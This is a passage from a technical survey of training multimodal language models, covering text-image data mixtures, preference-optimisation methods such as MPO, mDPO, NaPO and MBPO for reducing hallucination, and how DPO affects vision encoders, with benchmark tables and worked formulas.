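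A developer who can obtain hard images should probably train on them. When the researchers replaced the hard text in Mix+ with hard images, Eagle reached 99.8% on hard Table Readout images and 86.0% on hard text, which it had not trained on. Mix+ with the same amount of data reached 73.2% on the images. Training on hard text is useful mainly where hard problems are plentiful as text but scarce as images.

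The gains on ordinary visual benchmarks were mixed. Park and colleagues added their puzzle images, both easy and hard, to Eagle's general instruction tuning. Accuracy on MMMU's college-level questions rose from 35.4% to between 38.2% and 38.8%. They highlight a 5.1-point gain on descriptive questions about charts from adding 60,000 puzzles, but adding 30,000 lowered the score by 2.4 points and adding 120,000 raised it by only 0.4. A version with 240,000 examples of Mix+, the mixture that teaches conversion, gained just 0.9 points on MMMU. Scores on MME, which asks yes-or-no questions, fell in every run.

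### What the gradients add

To see why some mixtures worked better, Park and colleagues compared gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the model's weights. Let $g_{\text{easy}}$ be the average gradient of the loss on easy images and $g_{\text{hard}}$ the average on hard images. A small training step of size $\eta$ along a gradient $g$ changes the loss on hard images by about

$$-\eta\; g\cdot g_{\text{hard}}$$

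Put $g_{\text{easy}}$ in place of $g$, then $g_{\text{hard}}$, and divide the first result by the second:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{g_{\text{easy}}\cdot g_{\text{hard}}}{g_{\text{hard}}\cdot g_{\text{hard}}}$$

A score of 1 means that a step on easy images lowers the hard-image loss as much as a step on hard images would. A score of 0 means that the easy-image step has no effect on that loss, and a negative score means that it makes the model worse at hard images. For example, if a model had two weights and gradients $g_{\text{hard}} = (2, 0)$ and $g_{\text{easy}} = (1, 3)$, the score would be $2/4 = 0.5$, so a step on easy images would lower the hard-image loss half as much as a step on hard images.

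On the row-by-row task, Mix had higher alignment than training on text and images without conversion, especially when the gradients were large and each step changed the model most. On Table Readout, Mix+ had higher alignment than Mix, and Align-Mix+ had the highest early in training. But the alignment score nearly restates the result it is meant to explain, since it measures how quickly training on easy images reduces the loss on hard ones. It does show that adding hard text made the easy images themselves more useful.

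The researchers split the loss on hard images into two parts, one for converting the image to a table and one for then solving the problem. Mix and Mix+ did equally well on the first part, but Mix did much worse on the second. When the researchers switched a half-trained model from Mix to Mix+, the conversion loss hardly changed and the solution loss fell sharply. On this task, easy images were enough for the models to learn conversion, and they learned to reason over long paths from hard text.

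### Instruction mixtures that are mostly text

Park and colleagues' text examples were versions of the same visual tasks. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested whether general text instructions also help. They trained every model on 186,000 instruction examples and varied only the share that was text. The share was 6% and 25% in copies of two existing recipes, and 75% in their own. The table shows average scores on eight text and five visual benchmarks.

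| Backbone | Share of text | Text benchmarks | Visual benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6% | 58.7% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 63.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 64.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 65.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 71.6% | 62.3% |

The models with 75% text did about as well on visual tasks as the best alternative, despite training on far fewer images. Because each image takes 576 tokens, the text-heavy mixture needed only about half as many training tokens as the mixture with 6% text. Images were still necessary, since the 3B model averaged only 47.0% on the visual benchmarks after tuning on text alone.

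Part of the visual gain probably came from learning to follow instructions. Before tuning, the models gave the same answer to every question, either "yes" or "no", in two of the five visual benchmarks, a fault that text examples can help correct. Tu and colleagues also left out specialised tasks such as reading text in images.

For the 8B model, raising the share of text from 6% to 75% increased the text average by 6.1 points and the visual average by 2.8. These scores don't measure the modality gap because the text and visual benchmarks aren't matched, but the same pattern on matched inputs would widen it. In TokenSwap, adding plain-text examples widened Qwen2-VL-7B's gap.

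### Mixed Preference Optimization

In November 2024, Wang, Chen and colleagues on the InternVL team reported that instruction-tuned models could do worse when they reasoned step by step. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), InternVL2-8B scored 58.3% on MathVista with direct answers and 56.8% with reasoning. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between training and use. In supervised training, the model predicts each token from correct earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own, which may contain mistakes. The longer the answer, the more those mistakes can build up.

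Their remedy, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), trains on about three million preference pairs. For questions with a known answer, the team sampled several solutions and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. For open-ended questions, they cut a response in half and had the model finish it without the image. They used the original as the preferred response and the new version as the rejected one.

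MPO adds two terms to the DPO loss. With $s(y)$ again standing for the change in a response's log-probability since training began,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_q + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g$$

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)-\delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta-\beta s(y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_g = -\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

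The $w$ factors weight the losses. The quality term $\mathcal{L}_q$ scores each response separately, relative to $\delta$, a running average of earlier rewards. The generation term $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response, divided by that response's length in tokens, $|y_w|$.

For the baker's question, DPO gave the same loss whether the preferred response's log-probability rose from −20 to −18 or fell to −21. With $\delta = 0$, the quality term is also nearly the same in both cases (1.24 and 1.26). But the generation term penalises the fall. If the preferred response has 20 tokens, the term is 0.90 after the rise and 1.05 after the fall.

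The team's comparison of training methods also suggests that the generation term matters. On M3CoT, a set of science and reasoning questions with pictures, models trained with DPO or its variants gained little or nothing from reasoning before they answered. When the researchers added the generation term, which is a supervised loss, reasoning helped with every variant they added it to.

They also compared MPO with supervised tuning on the preferred responses alone. POPE, in the last two columns, tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

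| InternVL2-8B | M3CoT, direct | M3CoT, reasoning | MathVista, direct | MathVista, reasoning | POPE, direct | POPE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 59.3 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 86.9 | 82.9 |
| Supervised | 63.9 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| MPO | 77.2 | 79.2 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 87.0 | 88.1 |

After supervised tuning alone, the model scored higher on M3CoT and MathVista when it reasoned than when it answered directly. Supervised tuning also accounts for 7.4 of the 10.2 points that MPO gained on MathVista with reasoning. So a lack of worked examples, the problem that Zhang and colleagues identified, probably explains much of the original drop. The mismatch may still matter, because InternVL2 models wrote the preferred responses, which makes them closer to what the model produces in use. Preferences contributed more on M3CoT, about half of a 22-point gain, but some of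 the training questions came from M3CoT.

Wang and colleagues did not test text versions of their visual problems. They ran 13 text-only benchmarks, where the average rose from 62.1 to 63.0 after MPO, although the training data contained no text-only examples. Accuracy on typed GSM8K problems fell from 75.6% to 75.0%. Visual scores rose by much more, so the gap may well have narrowed, but the text and visual problems differ. MathVerse, one of their visual benchmarks, could have provided a closer comparison because it presents the same problems with varying amounts of the content in text and in the image. They report only the version with everything in the image, where the 8B model rose from 20.4% to 25.0%.

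The team kept MPO in its later models. For *InternVL3*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on text and images together in a single pretraining stage, then applied supervised tuning and MPO. *InternVL3.5* (2025) follows MPO with online reinforcement learning, which samples new responses during training. It describes MPO as an efficient first step with a lower performance ceiling than the online method.

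In Sun and colleagues' GSM8K tests, InternVL3-8B had a 35-point gap and InternVL3.5-8B had none. Training that includes MPO can therefore still leave a large gap, as it did in InternVL3-8B. The reinforcement learning added for InternVL3.5 may have contributed to the improvement, but other parts of the recipe changed too, and the much larger InternVL3.5-241B still had a sizeable gap on VISTA-Bench.

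## mDPO and MBPO: preference pairs that penalise ignoring the image

Large multimodal models sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture, which researchers call hallucination. One suspected cause is the language prior. Most kitchens have a sink, for instance, so a model may mention one when describing a photograph of a kitchen that doesn't show it. Developers can try to correct this with preference optimisation by pairing an accurate description with one that contains invented details. Early attempts with DPO gave inconsistent results, and researchers often blamed the preference data.

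Wang, Zhou and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *MDPO* (June 2024). They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with all the images removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, a 96-question test for hallucination about pictures. If anything, the version trained without images did slightly better.

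The researchers conclude that DPO had taught the model preferences that don't depend on the image. This is the weakness in the baker example, where a model can learn to prefer worked solutions to bare numbers without looking at the picture. The comparison would be more convincing if DPO had improved the model more. With images, it raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale of 0 to 6, so there was little improvement that the images could have contributed to.

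Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, found a similar result in LLaVA-1.5 after preference training. Covering 100 images with heavy noise changed the model's performance by only 9%. A model can rely so little on the image before any preference training, so the figure alone doesn't show that DPO was the cause.

### Making the image the only difference

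mDPO adds two terms to the DPO loss. Let $s(m,y)$ be the change in the log-probability of response $y$ since training began, when the input includes image $m$. Standard DPO compares $s(m,y_w)$ with $s(m,y_l)$, two responses to one image. The new conditional term compares one response under two images, the original $m_w$ and a damaged copy $m_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(m_w,y_w) - s(m_l,y_w)\,]\big)$$

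The response is the same on both sides, so its length and style can't help the model tell the two apart. To see what the term does encourage, write $G$ for the amount by which the original image raises the log-probability of the response, compared with the damaged one:

$$G = \log\pi(y_w\mid m_w) - \log\pi(y_w\mid m_l), \qquad s(m_w,y_w) - s(m_l,y_w) = G_\theta - G_{\text{ref}}$$

The loss therefore falls when the response comes to depend more on having the full image than it did in the reference model.

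Suppose the reference model gives the correct solution to the baker's question a log-probability of −20 with the whole picture and −26 with a small piece of it, so $G_{\text{ref}} = 6$. After training, the values are −19 and −30, so $G_\theta = 11$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474. Only one point of the five-point increase in $G$ came from making the solution more likely given the whole picture. The other four came from making it less likely when most of the picture is missing, which doesn't help a user who sends the whole picture.

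The derivation behind DPO also doesn't fully apply to mDPO's conditional term. In DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses have the same input. In the conditional term, the images differ, so the two values of $Z$ differ and don't cancel, but mDPO leaves both out. The term has the same form as DPO's loss but lacks its theoretical justification, so the case for it has to rest on results.

The second addition, the anchoring term, addresses DPO's other weakness, which is that the loss can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely:

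$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s(m_w,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

With $\delta = 0$, the default, this term is 0.598 if the preferred response's log-probability has risen by 2 and 0.744 if it has fallen by 1. The term discourages a fall but can't prevent one. The InternVL team's MPO uses the same expression in its quality term. mDPO's full loss is the unweighted sum of the DPO, conditional and anchoring terms.

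### mDPO's results and later re-runs

Wang and colleagues compared DPO and mDPO on the same 10,000 pairs. The third column of the table gives the sentence-level CHAIR rate, the share of descriptions that mention at least one object missing from the picture. The last column gives the share of objects in the pictures that the model mentioned, measured on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark.

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | Descriptions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
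|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

The conditional term matters more than the anchor. The share of Bunny's descriptions that included an invented object rose from 27.0% to 40.3% without the conditional term, and to 34.3% without the anchor.

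About half of Bunny's gain on MMHal-Bench came from questions that make a false claim about the picture, one of the benchmark's eight question types. The score on these questions was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. A model has to check the picture to notice a false claim, so this is a good sign that the model relied more on the image, although each type has only about a dozen questions. Scores on questions about objects' attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08.

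Other teams have had less success with mDPO. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 5,000 pairs with human corrections. Plain DPO cut the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 51.0% to 37.5%, while mDPO cut it only to 49.8%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mDPO lowered the rate from 18.1% to 14.9%, a difference of about three answers, but accuracy fell from 70.5% to 67.4% on HallusionBench, a test of visual and factual errors, and by 1.3 points on MMVP, which tests fine visual distinctions.

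Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned mDPO as carefully as its inventors did. The data may be another reason. If human annotators change only the wrong details in a response, the two responses in a pair share most of their wording and style. The model then has little to learn from except the details, so plain DPO may already require the model to use the image.

### Harder images and blind answers

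mDPO's inventors made the damaged image by taking a random crop of less than 20% of the original. They also tried an unrelated picture, which gave a much worse result (40.7% of descriptions with an invented object, against 27.0%), presumably because it was too easy to tell from the original. Later work has raised the same objection to the crops. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, argue that a model can learn to recognise damage instead of content, and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) makes a similar criticism.

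Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by adding noise only to the parts of the image that match key words in the preferred response. Their method, modality-fair preference optimisation (MFPO), finds these regions with a segmentation model. It keeps mDPO's three kinds of loss term and trains on easier examples first. Trained on the same preference data, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in 13.4% of its descriptions with MFPO and 29.3% with mDPO.

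The image pairs account for only part of that reduction. The untrained model's rate was 53.6%, and MFPO without its image term brought it down to 21.9%. Text preferences and the anchor therefore account for roughly 32 of the 40 points, and the image pairs for the remaining 8.5. Adding noise to the whole image gave 21.7%, hardly better than using no image pairs, which supports the view that the model learns little from crudely damaged images.

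Kim and Yoon used pairs of real pictures instead, such as a butterfly facing left and the same kind of butterfly facing right. They chose pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically but DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, does not. After training on the same 5,000 examples, 28.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions included an invented object with DPO, 26.0% with DPO plus cropped images, and 12.3% with their full method. The full method also trains the model to prefer the right response for each picture in the pair, so the choice of pictures isn't the only difference.

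Another approach makes the rejected responses depend on the language prior instead of altering the images. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had the model answer without seeing the image, then used that answer as a rejected response. They also had it respond without seeing the question, which produced answers full of irrelevant visual detail.

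Blind answers are sometimes right. A model that can't see a photograph of a brown bear may well guess "brown", and training against that answer would be a mistake. Noise-aware preference optimisation (NaPO) therefore replaces DPO's loss on these pairs. If $p$ is the value of $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0<q\le 1$$

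Differentiating both shows that NaPO's gradient is DPO's multiplied by $p^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.5$, a pair that the model already ranks as labelled ($p = 0.9$) keeps 95% of its influence, while a pair that it strongly ranks the other way ($p = 0.1$) keeps 32%. Mislabelled pairs are more likely to have low $p$, so they do less harm. NaPO sets $q$ during training, using a higher value when the gap between the two responses is small.

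Zhang and colleagues also used VLind-Bench, a benchmark, to test whether the models could overcome their language prior. Higher scores are better in the second and third columns.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language prior score | Commonsense bias score | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6% |
| DPO | 25.4 | 39.4 | 32.0% |
| mDPO | 0.4 | 0.3 | 35.3% |
| NaPO, with blind answers | 44.0 | 58.9 | 25.7% |

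After mDPO training, the model hallucinated far fewer objects but still failed almost completely on the test of its language prior. A lower hallucination rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped relying on that prior.

The size of the contrast may be misleading, because a base score of exactly zero suggests that the 7B model had basic difficulty with the test's format, which DPO may have fixed and mDPO may not have. The 13B model's language-prior score was 20.9 before training, 21.2 after DPO, 16.9 after mDPO and 25.1 after NaPO. The order is the same, but the differences are much smaller.

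### How MBPO chooses its preferred answers

Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization (MBPO) combines preference pairs of this kind with reinforcement learning. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, begin by measuring how much an answer depends on its image. For a question $q$, an image $I$ and an answer $o$, the image information gain is

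$$\text{IIG}(o,q,I) = \log p(o\mid q,I) - \log p(o\mid q,I_b)$$

where $I_b$ is a blank image of the same size. This is mDPO's quantity $G$ with a blank picture in place of the crop.

Suppose a user sends the baker's question as a picture, with the typed request "Solve this." The model gives "18 rolls remain" a log-probability of −2 with the picture and −9 with a blank one. The picture raises the log-probability by $-2-(-9) = 7$, which makes the answer about 1,100 times as likely ($e^7$). Suppose instead that the question is "What colour is the banana?" and the answer "yellow" has a log-probability of −0.1 with the picture and −0.4 with a blank one. The gain is only 0.3. The answer is right, but the model would probably have given it without the picture.

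A high gain doesn't mean that an answer is correct, because a model that misreads the picture can make a wrong answer much more likely. Long answers also have an advantage, because the formula sums log-probabilities over all tokens without dividing by length. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) later used a related measure to select both whole examples and individual tokens for training.

Liu and colleagues took 60,000 examples from a visual instruction set, calculated each answer's gain with the small model Qwen2-VL-2B, and used the 10,000 answers with the highest gain as the preferred responses.

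### Rejected answers from perturbed images

To produce the rejected responses, the researchers altered each image so that the preferred answer $o_w$ became less likely:

$$I_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(I_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{I}\log p(o_w\mid q,I_t)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to make the preferred answer more likely. The method moves each value the opposite way by a fixed amount, $\alpha = 4/255$ of the full range, and $\Pi$ keeps the image within a set distance of the original. After 20 such steps, the model answers the question from the altered image, and that answer becomes the rejected response. Training uses the original image with both responses.

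In one example, the preferred answer describes a dog sticking its head out of a car window and licking its nose. Given the altered image, Qwen2-VL-7B answered that the dog seemed to be riding in a stroller. Given an image with random noise added instead, it answered that the dog was in a car, looking out with its mouth open. This answer is nearly right, so it would make a poor rejected response.

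Liu and colleagues attribute the answers from altered images to the language prior. Some look like guesses from the question. Asked about the historical landmarks in a picture that appears to show a castle, Qwen2-VL-7B named the Colosseum and the Pantheon. But another answer mentioned a stroller, which is an odd guess from the question "What is the dog doing in the image?" The alteration may sometimes make the vision encoder represent things that aren't in the image, instead of hiding things that are. A preference pair built from such an answer would still teach the model to prefer the accurate answer, but it wouldn't specifically penalise ignoring the image.

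### Online questions and the combined loss

The other part of MBPO's data is about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from the same instruction set. The model generates 16 responses to each question during training. A correct response receives a reward of 2 and a wrong one 0.

The rewards become advantages as in GRPO. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B what kind of tennis shot a woman was hitting, 13 of its 16 responses correctly chose "forehand". Each correct response has an advantage of 0.48 and each wrong one has −2.08, so training penalises each of the rare mistakes more strongly than it rewards each correct response. A preference pair with rewards of 2 and 0 gets advantages of 1 and −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation.

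MBPO then trains on both kinds of data together. Let $\rho_j$ be the probability of response $j$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model at the last update, and let $A_j$ be its advantage. Each response contributes

$$c_j = \min\big(\rho_j A_j,\ \text{clip}(\rho_j,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_j\big)$$

and training maximises

$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{B}\Big\{\sum_{\text{pairs}}\frac{c_w+c_l}{2} \;+\; \sum_{\text{online}}\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}c_j \;-\; \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}$$

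where $B$ is the number of examples in the batch. The clipping removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a factor of about $1\pm\epsilon$ in one update, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalises drift from the original model.

Using GRPO on the preference pairs isn't quite reinforcement learning, because its ratio $\rho_j$ is designed for responses the model wrote, and the preferred answers come from the instruction set. In practice, training on the pairs makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, within the clipping limits. The complete training took about three hours on four H100s.

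### Separating the two parts of MBPO

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B include separate runs with each part of the method. MM-Vet consists of open-ended questions that combine several visual skills, and GPT-4o grades the answers. AI2D tests understanding of school science diagrams.

| Training | Descriptions with an invented object | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | MM-Vet | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
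| None | 14.1% | 42% | 62.2 | 82.6 |
| Pairs from random noise | 12.4% | 38% | 61.5 | 82.6 |
| Pairs from perturbed images | 7.5% | 38% | 61.3 | 82.5 |
| Online questions | 9.1% | 36% | 63.0 | 82.7 |
| Full MBPO | 6.4% | 33% | 64.4 | 82.5 |

The perturbed-image pairs can account for most of the drop in invented objects. Used alone, they lowered the rate by 6.6 points, compared with 7.7 for the full method and 1.7 for pairs made with random noise. But the online questions alone lowered it by 5.0 points, even though the model only has to pick an option or answer yes or no. The two effects overlap, so the 7.7 points can't be divided exactly between them.

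Online training explains much of the gain on MM-Vet. Alone, it raised the score by 0.8 points, while the perturbed-image pairs lowered it by 0.9. Together they raised it by 2.2, more than the separate results would suggest. The combination may help, but differences of a point or two could be chance, and the researchers give no margins of error. On the older Qwen2-VL-7B, the pairs added 1.9 points, online training added 3.1, and both together added 3.7.

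Other preference data also produced some of the MM-Vet gain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.8 when trained on the pairs from POVID, an earlier method, only 0.6 points below MBPO. MBPO's advantage was clearer on invented objects, where the model trained on POVID's pairs had a rate of 10.5%.

AI2D scores stayed flat in every run. Liu and colleagues infer that preference training can't add factual knowledge, which is plausible, since neither the pairs nor the online questions were chosen to teach science. The flat scores also mean that whatever improved the model's descriptions of photographs didn't help it interpret diagrams.

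### Fewer invented objects, or fewer objects

A model can lower its hallucination rate by naming only the objects it is surest of. mDPO may have had this effect on Bunny, which mentioned fewer invented objects but also fewer real ones (67.4% of those in AMBER's pictures, down from 75.6%). Wang and colleagues consider the loss minor.

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with preference training. All four invented fewer objects than the base model, but they also named fewer kinds of object, between 2.1 and 2.8 per description compared with 3.2. None of the four was significantly better than the base model on a single score combining accuracy and coverage.

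Lee then made the base model stop writing earlier, by raising the score of the token that ends a description. The training of one version, RLAIF-V, had cut the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 14.4% to 3.4%. The base model, stopped early enough to cover as many real objects as RLAIF-V did, reached about 7.6%. Stopping early therefore reproduced

$$1 - \frac{7.64-3.39}{14.39-3.39} \approx 61\%$$

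of the improvement without any training. For three of the four versions, across two sets of photographs, the share was between 58% and 86%. In the fourth, the original improvement was too small for the share to mean much.

Early stopping works because models tend to invent objects late in a description, after covering the obvious ones. But the trained models hadn't simply learned to write less. RLAIF-V's descriptions were slightly longer than the base model's (93 words against 90), and matching the base model's length to theirs reproduced at most 22% of the improvement for these three versions. Comparing response lengths, a common check, would therefore miss most of the effect. *CHiP* (2025) likewise reports lower coverage at a similar length.

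Lee also forced the three trained models to keep writing. They recovered only 2% to 9% of the coverage they had lost, and at least 94% of the added mentions were of objects they had already named. Yet the base model's description of the same photograph included about half of the real objects the trained models had missed. Training seems to have made the models less likely to name objects that the base model could recognise.

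Part of the improvement was still real. At equal coverage, RLAIF-V's share of invented objects remained 4.3 to 5.0 points below the base model's.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO cut the share of invented objects on AMBER from 7.4% to 4.4% while coverage rose slightly, so the model wasn't just saying less. On Bunny, the share fell from 9.8% to 4.9%, but coverage also fell, so some of the improvement may come from the model saying less. MFPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage on AMBER by 4.7 points, and NaPO raised it by 3.1.

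MBPO's results don't include coverage, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 14.1% to 6.4% came from naming fewer objects. The higher MM-Vet score is some evidence against that explanation, since a model can't do well on open-ended questions by leaving things out. But on Qwen2-VL-7B, two measures of hallucination moved in opposite directions. With five steps of perturbation instead of 20, training on the pairs cut the rate of descriptions with an invented object from 10.9% to 4.5%, the best result for that model. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, where the model answers specific questions, rose from 34% to 40%. The training may have made the model's descriptions more careful without making its answers more accurate.

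### Image reliance and the modality gap

MBPO seems to make the model rely more on the image. When the researchers trained on the perturbed-image pairs alone, the information gain of the preferred answers rose steadily, while that of the rejected answers stayed low. Some rise was likely anyway, because training makes those preferred answers more probable when the image is present. Measuring the gain on new questions would be a better test. mDPO's large improvement on questions with false claims is more persuasive, since those questions weren't in its training data.

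However, relying more on the image doesn't necessarily narrow the modality gap. Qwen3-VL-8B had a 63-point gap on GSM8K when the question appeared only in the picture, so it already had to use the image to answer. Its main difficulty was missing written reasoning, which a penalty for ignoring the image wouldn't directly address.

These methods have a better chance of narrowing the gap where a model can guess from the surrounding text. In TokenSwap, for example, a picture replaces one word in a sentence, and the rest of the sentence often suggests the missing word. If the model relies on that guess and the picture shows something less expected, more attention to the picture should raise accuracy on the image version without changing accuracy on the text version.

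But preference training can also change a model's text answers. In the comparison on Bunny, training without images did as well as training with them, so what the model learned there didn't come from the images. Skills learned that way might improve answers to typed and pictured questions equally, leaving the gap unchanged. MBPO's online questions could have a similar effect if the model partly learns from them how to handle multiple choice.

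The main tests of mDPO and MBPO contain no text versions of the visual questions, so their results, including the rise in MM-Vet score from 62.2 to 64.4, can't show whether the modality gap narrowed.

Training can make a model less likely to follow the wrong source without making it treat the two sources equally. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B conflicting evidence in text and in images of text. Before training, the model strongly favoured the text in one order of presentation and the image in the other. DPO on 1,834 pairs made it follow misleading images less often overall, but strengthened its preference for text in the order where it already favoured text.

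mDPO compares an image with a damaged copy of itself, and MBPO compares answers from an image and a perturbed copy, so neither method trains the model to answer a picture as well as it would answer the equivalent text. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* instead builds preference pairs from matched inputs, taking the preferred response from typed text and the rejected one from an image of the same text.

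## What preference training does to image representations

A model that gives better answers after preference training may represent images differently, or it may only respond differently. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) test this in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* by removing the vision encoder after training and evaluating it alone. The reinforcement learning in their title is mostly DPO. *CHiP* instead plots the backbone's internal vectors for images and for descriptions of those images.

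### DPO against supervised training

Song and colleagues built models from four sizes of the SigLIP2 encoder and four sizes of the Qwen2.5 backbone. After ordinary training on about 3.2 million visual examples, each model went through a further stage that updated all its weights. This stage was either supervised training on 20,000 preferred responses from the InternVL team's MPO data or DPO on the same responses paired with rejected ones. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing a DPO model with the same model before DPO, because both get extra training, although DPO also learns from the 20,000 rejected responses.

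DPO did better overall than supervised training on 16 visual benchmarks. Song and colleagues reported that its lead was largest on documents, charts and fine visual detail, which prompted them to examine the encoder. They then repeated the comparison with shorter responses, in case the original data favoured DPO. The table shows DPO's lead, in points, for a 3B backbone.

| Training responses | Text and charts | Visual detail | Knowledge | All 16 benchmarks |
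|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Under 60 words, no reasoning tags | 0.3 | 2.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Under 30 words | 0.1 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The lead on text and charts almost disappeared. Most of it had come from ChartQA, where the supervised model scored 58.5% after training on the original mixture and 64.6% without the long responses. The long responses had probably taught it a style of answer that lowered its score. The lead on visual detail remained, which is better evidence of a visual effect, though with a 1.5B backbone it shrank from 2.9 to 1.3 points.

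The tables give no scores for the models before the last stage, so DPO may have raised scores or supervised training may have lowered them. The runs with less data suggest that supervised training lowered them somewhat. With 3,000 examples, the 1.5B model averaged 60.4% after DPO and 56.4% after supervised training. At the batch size used, 3,000 examples allow only about a dozen updates per pass, and DPO's learning rate was low, so the starting score was probably already near 60%. With more data, the supervised model's average rose to 59.5%.

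DPO can do harm too. With 150,000 examples and the other settings unchanged, its average fell to 54.7%.

### Testing the encoder alone

To test what the encoder had learned, Song and colleagues detached it and the connecting module, froze both, and trained a linear classifier on their output to label ImageNet photographs. For an encoder trained with a 3B backbone, accuracy was 1.83 points higher after DPO than after supervised training. For a smaller encoder trained with a 1.5B backbone, it was 1.96 points higher, and the DPO and supervised versions both scored around 50%.

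The backbone's size mattered more than the training method. After DPO, an encoder trained with a 7B backbone scored 4.4 points higher than the same encoder trained with a 0.5B one. The researchers suggest that a larger backbone sends the encoder more informative gradients.

A second test trained a small network to label each patch of a photograph by what it shows, to check whether the encoder preserves location. DPO did better with all six encoders tested, by 1.08 points for one version of CLIP. Neither test uses the backbone, so the two training methods must have produced visual vectors that differ in the information they contain or in how easily it can be extracted. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO had similar leads over supervised training, of 1.93 points on ImageNet and 1.83 on patches.

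The DPO loss suggests a reason. Let $A$ be the encoder's output and $p$ the value of $\sigma$ in the loss. The gradients that reach the encoder are

$$\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\nabla_A\log\pi(y_w), \qquad \nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta(1-p)\big[\nabla_A\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla_A\log\pi(y_l)\big]$$

In one training pair, both responses open with the same words, saying that there are curtains on the window. One then calls the curtains floral and the other calls them white. The shared opening has the same gradient in both responses, so it cancels in DPO and leaves the gradient from the words about the curtains' appearance, whereas supervised training keeps the gradient from every word.

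Song and colleagues' gradient maps fit this account. DPO's gradients were concentrated on the part of the picture that the question was about, while those from supervised training were more scattered. When the model was asked to describe the whole photograph, both methods' gradients spread across it. But the maps show only a few selected examples, with the model trained on one example at a time.

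### Whether the encoder improves

Other evidence indicates that the gains from reinforcement learning occur in the backbone. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on simple games and a navigation task, and probed it at 11 points during training. In a game set on a frozen lake, the accuracy of a probe for the number of holes in the ice stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% on the encoder's output, with no upward trend, but rose from 80.6% to as high as 93.3% on a middle layer of the backbone.

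The model also became better at answering questions about these scenes, by up to about 11 points. The backbone attended slightly more to visual tokens after training. When the researchers increased that attention in the untrained model, they recovered part of the gain without changing any weights.

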